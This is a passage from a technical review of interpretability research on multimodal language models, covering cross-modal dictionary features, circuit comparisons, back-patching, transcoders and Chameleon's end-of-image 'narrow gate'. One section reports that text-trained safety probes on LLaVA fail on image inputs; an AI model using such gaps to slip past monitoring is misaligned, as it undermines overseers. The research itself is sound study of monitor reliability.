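To test this assumption, the researchers trained separate dictionaries on the image and text vectors of four such models. They paired features that tended to be active on matching images and captions, then measured the distance between their directions as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The more consistently two features were active together, the closer their directions tended to be, but even for the best-matched pairs the distances were not centred near zero. In CLIP, the image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, or an angle of about 55 degrees.

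Some of that distance could come from training the dictionaries separately, which introduces random differences. With a correlation of 0.67, one feature could also cover a slightly broader concept than the other. But random differences alone seem unlikely to explain 55 degrees. When the Oxford group retrained PaliGemma 2's dictionaries with another seed, the average cosine was 0.93, or about 22 degrees. That comparison probably understates the randomness here, because both versions started from the same parent dictionary.

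If the directions do differ, using a separate feature for each modality reduces the reconstruction error. A single feature for baseball in both modalities would do best by pointing halfway between the two directions, which would leave 21% of the squared length of each unexplained. Two features would leave nothing unexplained. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove that separate features give the lowest error when very few concepts are active at once and the dictionary has at least two features available per concept. A dictionary with fewer features has to merge some directions. Two dictionaries of different sizes could therefore lead to different estimates of how many concepts the same model shares across modalities.

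Their solution is to train a dictionary for each modality and match the features afterwards. This reconstructed the vectors better than forcing both modalities to use the same features, and improved steering and caption-based image search.

Changing how features are selected from the dictionary can also reduce splitting. An ordinary sparse autoencoder scores all its features against the same activation in one step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and scores the features again on what remains.

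Suppose a picture of a cat has the activation $(3, 1)$, where the first coordinate indicates a picture and the second a cat. The dictionary has a picture feature $(1, 0)$, an outdoor photograph feature $(0.96, -0.28)$ and a cat feature $(0, 1)$, and it can use two of them.

| Feature | Score on the activation | Score after subtracting the picture feature |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 3 | 0 |
| Outdoor photograph | 2.6 | −0.28 |
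| Cat | 1 | 1 |

Selecting the two highest scores in one step gives "picture" and "outdoor photograph", which mostly repeat each other. Matching pursuit selects "picture", subtracts it, and then selects "cat". If the word "cat" has the activation $(-3, 1)$ and the dictionary has a text feature $(-1, 0)$, the same procedure selects "text" and then "cat", so the cat feature is active in both images and text.

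To measure splitting, Costa and colleagues divide a feature's average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. The score is 1 for features that respond only to images and 0 for those that respond only to text. On CLIP's vectors for captioned photographs, most features from ordinary autoencoders scored near 0 or 1. Matching pursuit produced many more features with scores in between. Results were similar for three other models.

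As with the mixed features in the speech model, a score near 0.5 doesn't guarantee a shared concept. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that subtracting modality-specific information reveals the shared features. Their experiments also concern the final vectors of CLIP-like models, and the residual stream of a language model may behave differently.

When a concept is split between text and images, a dictionary trained only on text has no image feature for it, so a picture either activates the text feature or goes undescribed. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude shows that a text feature can activate on a picture. The distances in CLIP suggest that the response could be considerably weaker than on text, even for the same concept. If the image and text directions were 55 degrees apart, the feature would be only 58% as strong on a picture as on a word, before any threshold or offset.

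### Text-trained safety probes on image input

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something specific from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. It resembles the deception alarm more than a dictionary does. *Internal Activation Revision* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations for text requests, then tested them on requests that included an image.

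A separate probe was trained for each attention head, using the head's output at the last token of the request. On a second set of text requests, about 85% of the probes were more than 80% accurate. On requests with images, accuracy fell by about 35%, and nearly every probe was about as accurate as random guessing. Results were similar when the two text sets were swapped. The probes were trained on LLaVA's own text activations, so the failure can't be due to features changing when the model gained vision.

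The image set makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. Half of its 1,000 examples are harmful requests, and the other half come from two groups that, according to the study, also contain unsafe requests or images. If the second half also counts as harmful, the set has no safe examples, and accuracy is only the share of harmful requests the probes detected. If it counts as safe, many of its labels are questionable, and a probe that correctly flagged every harmful request could score only 50%.

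Plots of the last token's activations also suggest a mismatch. Requests with images lay far from both sets of text requests at early, middle and final layers, while the two text sets overlapped. For requests with images, a text-trained probe would therefore be applied to activations unlike those it was trained on, even at a text position.

If the difference is mostly a constant offset, subtracting it could restore much of the probes' accuracy. If each concept shifts in its own way, as in CLIP, the probes would need training examples with images. The second part of the study gives some support for this approach. Li and colleagues steered LLaVA and two other vision-language models towards safer answers with directions calculated from a few hundred examples. Pairs of safe and unsafe responses to requests with images worked best among the kinds of example they compared.

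## The same task in words and in pictures: circuits compared

Li and colleagues tested text-trained probes on LLaVA. Each probe read a single attention head, so the probes may have failed on images because a model uses different heads when part of its input is a picture. Nikankin and colleagues investigated this by giving models the same tasks in text and in images and comparing the circuits.

The study covers Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B, which are vision-adapted, and Gemma-3-12B, which is natively multimodal. It only compares text and image inputs within the same model, so it bears on whether a circuit found with text also handles images. It doesn't test whether a text-only model's circuits persist in a multimodal one, because it included no text-only models.

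### Five tasks in two versions

| Task | Text version | Image version | Gemma 3 accuracy, text | Gemma 3 accuracy, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Generated picture of objects | 89.3% | 73.4% |
| Arithmetic | Typed calculation | The calculation in black on white | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Colour ordering | Description of four coloured objects in a row | Rendered scene with four objects | 76.1% | 46.0% |
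| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph of the person or landmark | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Sentiment | First 20 tokens of a scene description | Generated picture of the scene | 98.7% | 92.6% |

The researchers checked the generated pictures by hand and removed photographs that gave away the answer, such as a basketball player holding a basketball.

Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL did better with text than with images on every task. Pixtral did better with images on counting (66.1%, against 49.3% with text) and slightly better with images on colour ordering. It got about a quarter of the arithmetic questions right in either version, so its arithmetic circuits are less informative than the others.

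In each prompt, the data positions contain the list or the image, the query positions contain the question, and the model produces its answer at the last position. The question has almost the same wording in the text and image versions, so the wording can't explain any difference between the circuits at the query positions.

### How the researchers found the circuits

A component in this study is an attention head or a single neuron at a particular position. The test for whether a component matters uses two prompts, one whose answer is "two" and another whose answer is "three". The model runs on the first prompt, but the component is given the activation it had on the second. If this makes "three" much more likely relative to "two", the component matters for counting.

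A model has too many components to test each one this way, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated the effects with attribution patching. Let $a_u$ and $a'_u$ be the activations of component $u$ on the two prompts, and let LD be the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The estimated importance is

$$E(u) = \left|(a'_u - a_u)\cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left.\frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a_u}\right|_{i}\right|$$

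The gradient measures how much the preference changes for a small change in the activation. Multiplying it by the difference in activation between the two prompts approximates the effect of the swap. Because the model is not linear, an estimate from the gradient at one point can be inaccurate, so the researchers averaged the gradient over five points on the path between the two prompts' input vectors.

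They ranked the components by this score, kept a certain percentage from the top, and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuit. This is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the other prompt:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

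Suppose the full model scores the right answer 10 points above the wrong one, but 10 points below it when all of its components' outputs come from the other prompt. If the circuit alone scores the right answer 6 points above the wrong one, its faithfulness is $(6 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.8$.

For each task and modality, the researchers used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%, a conventional threshold taken from earlier circuit research. Requiring 100% would add many components with tiny effects, and two circuits that each include most of the model must overlap. A much lower threshold could leave out necessary steps. The researchers found each circuit on three quarters of the prompts and measured its faithfulness on the rest.

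Gemma 3's text circuits contained 2% to 10% of its components, and its image circuits contained 5% to 20%. Image circuits were also larger than text circuits in the other models, which Nikankin and colleagues expected because an image takes up more positions than a short text.

### How much the circuits overlap

The researchers measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They calculated it separately for attention heads and neurons, then averaged the two values, because neurons far outnumber heads and would otherwise dominate the result.

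Large circuits overlap by chance, so the researchers also measured the overlap of two random circuits of the same sizes and rescaled the result:

$$\text{NIoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

If the real circuits have an overlap of 0.30 and the random ones 0.10, the normalised overlap is $(0.30 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) \approx 0.22$. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits.

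Text and image circuits shared 18% of their components on average across models and tasks. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the last position. The 12% is the most surprising because the question is the same in both formats.

These percentages understate the overlap when one circuit is much larger than the other. In Gemma 3's counting task, the text circuit has 5% of the components and the image circuit has 20%. Even if the image circuit contained the entire text circuit, the intersection over union would be only $5/20 = 0.25$. Most of the extra components are probably at the data positions, so this may affect the query and answer figures less. But an overlap of 12% does not mean that only 12% of the text circuit's components reappear with images.

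Nikankin and colleagues give numbers only for the average of the three models and show each model's results in plots. They conclude that even models trained on text and images at once develop separate circuits for each. Gemma 3 is the only model in the study pretrained this way. Someone who used text prompts to find the heads behind a behaviour would have to search again using images.

### Swapping parts between circuits

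Nikankin and colleagues tested whether different components in the text and image circuits do the same job. They took the circuit for the text version of a task, replaced its query part with the query part of the image circuit, and measured the modified circuit's faithfulness on text prompts. They did the reverse on image prompts and averaged the two results. They repeated this with the answer part and the data part. For a lower bound, they swapped in the same number of random components.

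Swapping the query or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness. When the researchers swapped the data parts, faithfulness fell to the level of random components on every task. The circuits therefore seem to do interchangeable work once the model is reading the question and producing the answer, even though they mostly use different components for it. They process the list and the image in quite different ways. (The data swap is also cruder than the others. A word in a list has no matching image patch, so the researchers treated the swapped components as active at every data position.)

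Nikankin and colleagues interpret the interchangeable parts as redundancy, meaning that several components can do the same work. This complicates the overlap result, because if many heads can process the question, attribution patching may select somewhat different ones for any two sets of prompts, even two sets of text prompts with different wording. The overlap between two such text circuits would be a useful comparison, but they compare their results only with random circuits.

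These results favour monitoring a model at the question and answer positions rather than at the image tokens. This may still fail, since the probes on LLaVA failed at the last token.

### Back-patching

If the main difference lies in the data positions, better image representations at those positions might improve the answers. Nikankin and colleagues compared each image token with the most similar token in the matching text and found that similarity rose with depth. They suspected that it rose too late, after information from the image had already passed to later positions.

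Their remedy, back-patching, requires no training and runs the model twice. On the first run, they record the image tokens' activations at a late layer. On the second, they insert those activations at an earlier layer and let the model continue, so the layers in between process the image again from a more text-like starting point. They tried many pairs of layers, in windows of one, three or five layers, and reported the best setting for each task.

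Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. For Gemma 3, the share varies widely between tasks:

| Task | Gap between text and image (points) | Gain from back-patching (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour ordering | 30.1 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Factual recall | 14.2 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Sentiment | 6.1 | 5.5 | 90% |

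Gemma 3's image tokens already resembled the matching text through most of the network. The model's largest gains came from inserting activations at the earliest layers, where the resemblance was still weak. For sentiment, moving activations from around layer 23 to layer 3 worked best.

Back-patching also gives the model more computation, which could help by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller than those from back-patching the images in about 79% of cases. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, however, the control did better in more than half of the layer combinations. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, back-patching raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 65.7% to 70.3%, but there was no text version to serve as a control. Reporting the best of many settings probably makes all of these gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new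 questions.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared factual recall in vision-adapted models and their text-only originals. To answer a question about a photograph of a glacier, a model must recognise the glacier and then recall the fact. In the text-only models, the paper found two sites that mattered for recall, one in early layers at the tokens of the glacier's name and one in middle to late layers at the last token. When the input was an image, three LLaVA-style models used only the later site, because they recognised the glacier too late to use the early one.

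Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites whether they received a name or a picture. Gemma-3-12B answered 40% of the questions correctly in both cases, while LLaVA-MORE answered 23% correctly and the text-only model it was built on answered 41%.

This seems to conflict with the separate circuits and the 14-point gap that Nikankin and colleagues found in the same Gemma model. However, Venhoff and colleagues discarded every photograph that the model failed to identify, so their scores leave out recognition errors. They also compared whole layers, and two circuits can use different heads and neurons within the same layers.

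Back-patching recovered 13% of the accuracy lost on questions that the LLaVA models got wrong and their text-only originals got right. Inserting the original model's early-layer outputs for the name recovered 35% at well-chosen positions and 16% at random ones. These results are good evidence that the early recall step is missing, but they give little support to back-patching as a remedy for factual recall.

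*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) later used the method with better results. It examines prompts whose text contradicts something the model has memorised about a person or object. Models answered from memory more often when given a picture of the person or object than when given the name. Inserting image representations from late layers at the first layer brought the rate for pictures close to the rate for names. In Gemma, representations from fairly early layers were enough, while Ministral needed later ones.

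Evidence from LLaVA-1.5-7B also suggests that later positions stop using the image by the deep layers. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prevented the model from attending to the most attended tenth of its image tokens in layers 9 to 15, and accuracy on GQA fell from 62.0% to 54.1%. Blocking the least attended tenth had almost no effect. They also found that the model did not need image tokens in its deep layers, which fits what Rajaram and colleagues found in LLaVA-NeXT.

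In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that image tokens need many layers to become meaningful. They copied the image tokens' activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of PaliGemma, an 18-layer vision-adapted model. This barely changed the model's output, whereas doing the same with text tokens changed it drastically. They conclude that image tokens undergo little or no transformation.

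The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the output would also stay the same if the model had stopped using image tokens by layer 15. When Shanbhag and colleagues inserted the early activations into the middle layers, the output changed moderately. They also found that image tokens were very similar from one layer to the next, but small changes can add up over 18 layers.

### Induction heads before and after vision training

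In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared a multimodal model with its text-only original to test whether circuits persisted. They studied in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

Suppose a prompt shows a bird labelled "dax", a cup labelled "wug" and then a second cup without a label. In text-only models, two kinds of attention head work together on problems like this. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so the position of "wug" receives the information that a cup came just before it. An induction head at the final cup then attends to the position with that information and copies "wug" to the output.

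Huang and colleagues ranked all 576 attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B by how strongly they showed each pattern on examples with images. They made the same rankings for Qwen2.5-3B, its text-only original, replacing each image with the name of what it showed. Four of the multimodal model's top five previous-token heads were among the text-only model's top ten. Seven of its top ten were among the text-only model's top 20, where chance would give fewer than one. (The main text gives this second figure for induction heads as well, but the appendix supports it only for previous-token heads.)

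This comparison is a demanding test because it changes both the model and the modality. Heads that copy labels in a text-only model given words still do so in a multimodal model given pictures. That is more continuity than one might expect from the circuit overlaps Nikankin and colleagues report. But the two measures differ, since a head can keep its general attention pattern and still not be among the components that matter most for a particular task.

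Switching off the top five heads of each kind in Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the following effect on a task with two possible answers:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Top five previous-token heads | 0.65 |
| Top five induction heads | 0.58 |
| Both groups | 0.56 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |

The test used only 50 questions, so the drop for the previous-token heads amounts to four or five answers. Huang and colleagues don't report what happens when they switch off random heads. The effect of the induction heads is still large enough to be fairly convincing.

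During fine-tuning on 100 examples of this task, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's induction heads attended increasingly strongly to the correct label, and accuracy rose as they did. The previous-token heads hardly changed. From the start, the model always answered with one of the labels in the prompt, so fine-tuning taught it which label to copy.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B could already process images before this fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how inherited heads respond to further multimodal training, not what happened to them when the developers added vision. The evidence for that earlier stage is the similarity between the two models' rankings.

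Huang and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on artificial data, which let them control the order in which they introduced each modality. When they trained on one modality first and added a second later, the model kept its previous-token head and adapted its induction head to the new modality. Accuracy depended mainly on the first modality having many different classes, and the second needed far fewer.

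This reversed when they trained on both modalities together from the start. In the setting where each class appeared most often within a prompt, increasing the number of classes in the second modality from 2,048 to 8,192 raised accuracy from below 0.6 to about 0.9. Adding classes in the first modality made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the prompt layout, in which each label came directly after the item from the second modality.

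If images often come directly before the words that matter, a natively multimodal model could therefore develop induction heads that depend more on images than a vision-adapted model's do. This extrapolation from a toy model is speculative, and Huang and colleagues describe the connection to large models as only "a qualitative bridge".

Studies of retrieval heads also suggest that vision-adapted models inherit circuits. In text models, these heads, which make up less than 5% of the total, find the relevant part of a long input and route it to the output. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies heads that do this for regions of an image. Heads found in one vision-language model remained critical in another with the same underlying language model, even though the two had different image encoders, projectors and instruction tuning. Which heads perform this function therefore probably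 depends largely on the shared language model.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) compares the top 5% of text-retrieval heads in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B. Some heads are in the top 5% in both versions, and others only in the tuned version. The paper attributes the new ones to vision-language training, but the pretrained version had already been trained on images. The comparison therefore shows which heads remain in the top 5% after instruction tuning, but not how Gemma 3's heads relate to those of a text-only model.

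### Tracing circuits with transcoders

Attribution patching finds components that matter but doesn't identify the concepts they represent. Circuit tracing does both by following how features in one layer activate features in the next. Researchers developed it for text-only models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to Gemma-3-4B.

The method uses transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder takes the input to a layer's neurons and tries to predict their output, again using only a few features:

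$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output, and TopK keeps the largest activations (48 in this study) and sets the others to zero. Because the transcoder approximates the neurons' output, the researchers can replace the neurons with it and follow the computation through its features.

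The method holds the attention patterns fixed for a given prompt. The effect of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then the activation of $s$ times a constant weight, $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, and these effects add up to $t$'s total input. They form a graph from the image and the words to the answer. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular place, which is a significant omission if the model uses different heads for text and images.

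Yang and colleagues found that features representing a concept in both images and text appeared only from around layer 20 of 34. Most features in earlier layers represented only one modality. Wybitul and colleagues, however, found some correspondence between words and images at layer 1 of the same model. The modality gap might explain the difference between these results.

The model seemed to use visual features for part of some tasks. When it was given a picture of the sum 1 + 2, features for the appearance of the numeral 3 became active in the middle layers, although the picture contained no 3. This fits the separate arithmetic circuits for text and images that Nikankin and colleagues found in the larger Gemma 3 model.

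In another example, the researchers gave the model an image of Mars and asked it to complete a sentence about the planet. They suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with an image of Earth. The later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth.

When the picture showed a hand with six fingers, general hand features strongly activated the circuit for "five" and overwhelmed the features for the digit 6. The model has circuits that can count objects in a picture, but its strong association between hands and five seems to have outweighed them.

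These are individual cases. People grouped the features into circuits by hand. The researchers intervened on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its neurons and judged the effects qualitatively. Interpreting the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took about 20 hours on a high-end GPU, so a large sample would require a lot of GPU time.

Yang and colleagues trained the transcoders on text and images together. They also trained others on text alone, and these text-only transcoders left more of the variance unexplained, especially in the middle layers. But they tested each type on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how well a text-only transcoder would work on images.

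Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, added a control using the same 4-billion-parameter model. They used transcoders to find the ten image patches that contributed most to a word in a caption. Removing those patches made the word less likely. They then asked questions that didn't depend on the picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the patches that ranked highest for the answer had almost no effect, and the graphs showed few connections from the image to the answer. The method therefore does not produce a visual explanation every time an image is present.

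Damianos and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of the graph, using measures such as the distance between connected tokens. On 150 answers, the detector scored 0.68 (chance is 0.5), which is too unreliable for monitoring a deployed model.

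## Chameleon and Emu3: models trained on images and text from the start

Chameleon and Emu3 turn images into tokens and predict them the same way they predict words. Meta released Chameleon in 2024 in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Emu3 is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Gemma 3 also learned from images and text together, but an image encoder processes its images before they reach the language model. If training on images from the start changes how a model represents concepts, the change should be easiest to see in Chameleon and Emu3.

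### How a picture becomes tokens

An image tokenizer is a separately trained network that compresses a picture into a grid of vectors, then replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. The entry's number is the token. A matching network can turn the tokens back into an approximate picture, which is how these models produce images.

*MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes Chameleon's image tokenizer, which turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192. These codes share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries with the pieces of words. The photograph of the dog would therefore become 1,024 image tokens, followed by a handful of text tokens for the question.

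*Emu3* (2024) describes a similar design with a finer grid. A picture of the same size becomes 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768. The transformer closely follows Llama 2, a text-only model. The main change is a larger embedding layer to fit the image codes.

Chameleon represents a picture with about 1,000 codes, each chosen from 8,192 options and so worth 13 bits. That makes about 13,000 bits per picture, compared with 6.3 million for the raw pixels. This compression could easily erase small print in a scanned letter before the transformer processes the image.

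The codes also carry little meaning by themselves. Emu3's developers trained their tokenizer to reconstruct pictures and videos accurately, without using captions, so a code is more likely to stand for a patch of brown texture than for a dog. An encoder such as CLIP has already learned to match pictures with descriptions, but in Chameleon and Emu3 the transformer has to learn most of the relationship between textures and objects itself.

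### Keeping joint training stable

Training one transformer on both kinds of token was difficult. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, that Chameleon diverged about 20% of the way through training without a change to its attention layers. This means that its errors grew instead of continuing to shrink.

The change is called QK-norm. An attention head compares a query vector $q$ at one position with a key vector $k$ at another, and the score $q \cdot k$ determines how much attention the head pays. If all queries and keys double in length, every score becomes four times as large. Scores of 1 and 2 give attention weights of 27% and 73%, but scores of 4 and 8 give 2% and 98%. As the vectors grow, each head ends up attending to almost nothing but its highest-scoring position. QK-norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing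 them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\text{norm}(q_i)\cdot \text{norm}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) attributes the runaway scores to the queries and keys growing larger rather than aligning more closely, which is why rescaling helps.

Chameleon also needed a penalty called z-loss. The model turns its output scores $x_i$ into probabilities by computing $e^{x_i}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{x_j}$. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary training loss does nothing to stop the scores from drifting upwards together. Z-loss adds

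$$10^{-5}\,\log^2 Z$$

to the loss. If $\log Z$ reaches 100, the penalty is 0.1, enough to push the scores back down.

In later designs based on Chameleon, Meta's researchers also changed where normalisation takes place. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which each layer normalises its result before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any one layer can add. Lin and colleagues do something similar.

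According to An and colleagues, an unbalanced mixture of data taught early-fusion models to generate typical outputs regardless of the prompt. Emu3's developers worried that image tokens would dominate training because there are so many of them, so they gave errors on image tokens half the weight of errors on text tokens. For a picture with a 100-token caption, the image would still account for about 95% of the total weight.

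An and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call QK-norm and z-loss the clearest evidence that early fusion is a distinct kind of training, and deny that these fixes are generic tricks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a text-only model whose developers used z-loss with a coefficient ten times as large, citing Chameleon among others. *Purrception* (2025) reports that z-loss also prevented divergence in a model that only generates images. Mixing modalities may make training less stable, but the fixes alone are little evidence of whether Chameleon represents a dog in a picture and the word "dog" differently.

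### Separate regions for pictures and words

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra and colleagues directly examined the representations in Chameleon and Emu3 and compared them with those in four models built from text-only language models: LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U.

The researchers ran 10,000 captioned photographs through the models and measured the cosine similarity between image and text activations at every layer. In both sizes of Chameleon, the median similarity stayed below 0.10 throughout the network, meaning the two kinds of activation were nearly perpendicular. In Emu3, it fell from about 0.2 to 0 by the last layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and the remaining three models showed the same upward trend.

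Low similarity at the input is not unusual. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, across vision-language models and various datasets, similarity averages 0.02 between image and text tokens as they enter the language model and 0.21 between tokens of the same modality. Chameleon and Emu3 differ from other vision-language models in that their image-text similarity never rises as the tokens pass through the layers.

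Serra and colleagues also grouped the activations into clusters and calculated a homogeneity score, which is 1 when every cluster contains activations from only one modality. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer, while LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6.

Image and text tokens are not thoroughly mixed at a score of 0.6. With equal numbers of each, a model would score about 0.6 if every cluster were 92% one modality and 8% the other, or if 60% of the tokens were in pure clusters and the rest in evenly mixed ones. Even in LLaVA-OneVision, most tokens probably have neighbours of their own modality.

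Liang and colleagues found the same separation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon that also handles speech. They projected activations from layers 1, 5, 17 and 32 onto their directions of greatest variation, and text, images and speech formed distinct groups. They took this as a reason to give each modality its own weights.

### What a low cosine leaves open

A large modality part can hide a concept that pictures and words share, as with the cat and dog vectors used earlier to compare results from Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Chameleon may therefore seem to have separate features for pictures and words even if it does not. The following numbers are again made up for illustration.

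Suppose the activation for a picture of a dog is $x = m_{\text{img}} + c$ and the activation for the word "dog" is $y = m_{\text{text}} + c$. The part $c$ represents the concept, is identical in both, and has length 2. The parts $m_{\text{img}}$ and $m_{\text{text}}$ only indicate the modality, have length 10, and are perpendicular to each other and to $c$. Then

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{c \cdot c}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{104}\,\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.04$$

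This is well within the range that Serra and colleagues measured in Chameleon, although a feature that responds to the direction of $c$ would activate equally on the picture and the word.

The clusters would also be pure. If we add a picture of a cat whose concept part has length 2 and is perpendicular to the dog's, the two pictures are about 2.8 apart, while the dog picture is about 14.1 from the word "dog". Any method that groups nearby points will put the dog picture with the cat picture rather than with the word "dog".

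A high cosine can also mislead, by making unrelated inputs look similar. If every activation in a late layer shared a component of length 10, and a picture and an unrelated word each added a part of length 10 perpendicular to that component and to each other, their cosine would be 0.5. LLaVA-OneVision's higher cosine might therefore partly reflect a component shared by all its tokens. The caption test of the semantic hub hypothesis, which Chameleon passed, avoids this problem by comparing matched and mismatched pairs.

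The concept part may differ between modalities. If its text and image versions were 55 degrees apart, as Lee and colleagues found for baseball in CLIP, the cosine would fall only from 0.04 to 0.02. That difference would be hard to notice, even though a text feature would respond much more weakly to the picture. So the measurement can't distinguish a model in which text features work perfectly on pictures from one in which they work poorly.

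### The end-of-image token

Although image and text tokens stay so far apart, information about the picture still reaches the answer. Serra and colleagues found that it passes mainly through the special token that marks the end of the image. They call this token a "narrow gate".

The researchers looked for positions that text tokens attend to and that also contain information about the picture. To measure attention, they used 10,000 pictures of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by the unfinished sentence "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of the attention from text to the image part of the prompt between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15% to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the token's share never exceeded about 20%, and most of the attention went to ordinary image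 tokens.

In Chameleon-7B, attention was a poor guide to which position identifies the animal in a picture. From the middle layers on, the last ordinary image token received even more attention than the end-of-image token, between 66% and 86%. To test each position, the researchers used its activations to find each picture's 30 nearest neighbours and counted how many showed the same kind of animal. About 1% would match by chance. At the end-of-image token, the share of matches rose above 40% in Chameleon-7B and 25% in Emu3, while at the last image token it stayed near zero.

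The ordinary image tokens in both models contained information about the animal in early layers, but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the ordinary image tokens kept an overlap above 40%. Chameleon's image tokens may lose the information because they must help predict the next patch of the picture, and the animal's name is of little use for that in late layers. The text-to-speech model CosyVoice3 had a similar pattern, with few shared features left in the layers closest to the output.

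### Blocking the gate

To test whether the models need the gate, Serra and colleagues prevented text tokens from attending to it. Separately, they blocked attention to the image tokens and left the gate open. They ran both tests on 2,000 examples from each dataset:

| Model | Text tokens cannot attend to | VQAv2 (questions) | MS-COCO (captions) | Flickr30k (captions) | ImageNet (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
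| Chameleon-7B | Nothing blocked | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing blocked | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Emu3 | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing blocked | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
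| LLaVA-OneVision | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The caption scores measure agreement with captions that people wrote. The ImageNet column shows the neighbour overlap at the model's output, not the share of animals the model names correctly.

Blocking one token halves Chameleon-7B's score on questions and nearly eliminates its ability to write captions. The effect on Chameleon-34B is similar, with scores falling from 0.59 to 0.39 on questions and from 0.47 to 0.01 on MS-COCO captions.

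The table supports a weaker conclusion about Emu3 than the paper's text states. Serra and colleagues write that Emu3's performance falls by roughly 50% across tasks, but the table shows drops of 48% and 55% on captions, 31% on ImageNet and 16% on questions. They also write that blocking the image tokens does less harm than blocking the gate in both models, but on questions Emu3 scores lower with the image tokens blocked (0.42) than with the gate blocked (0.48). Emu3 seems to use both the gate and the image tokens.

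Besides the gate, the last image token also matters in Chameleon-7B. In the paper's appendix, blocking only that token lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.42 on questions, from 0.48 to 0.32 on MS-COCO and from 0.34 to 0.20 on Flickr30k. These drops account for most of the loss from blocking all the image tokens. Serra and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect of every special position other than the gate as unnoticeable, which fits Chameleon-34B much better than Chameleon-7B.

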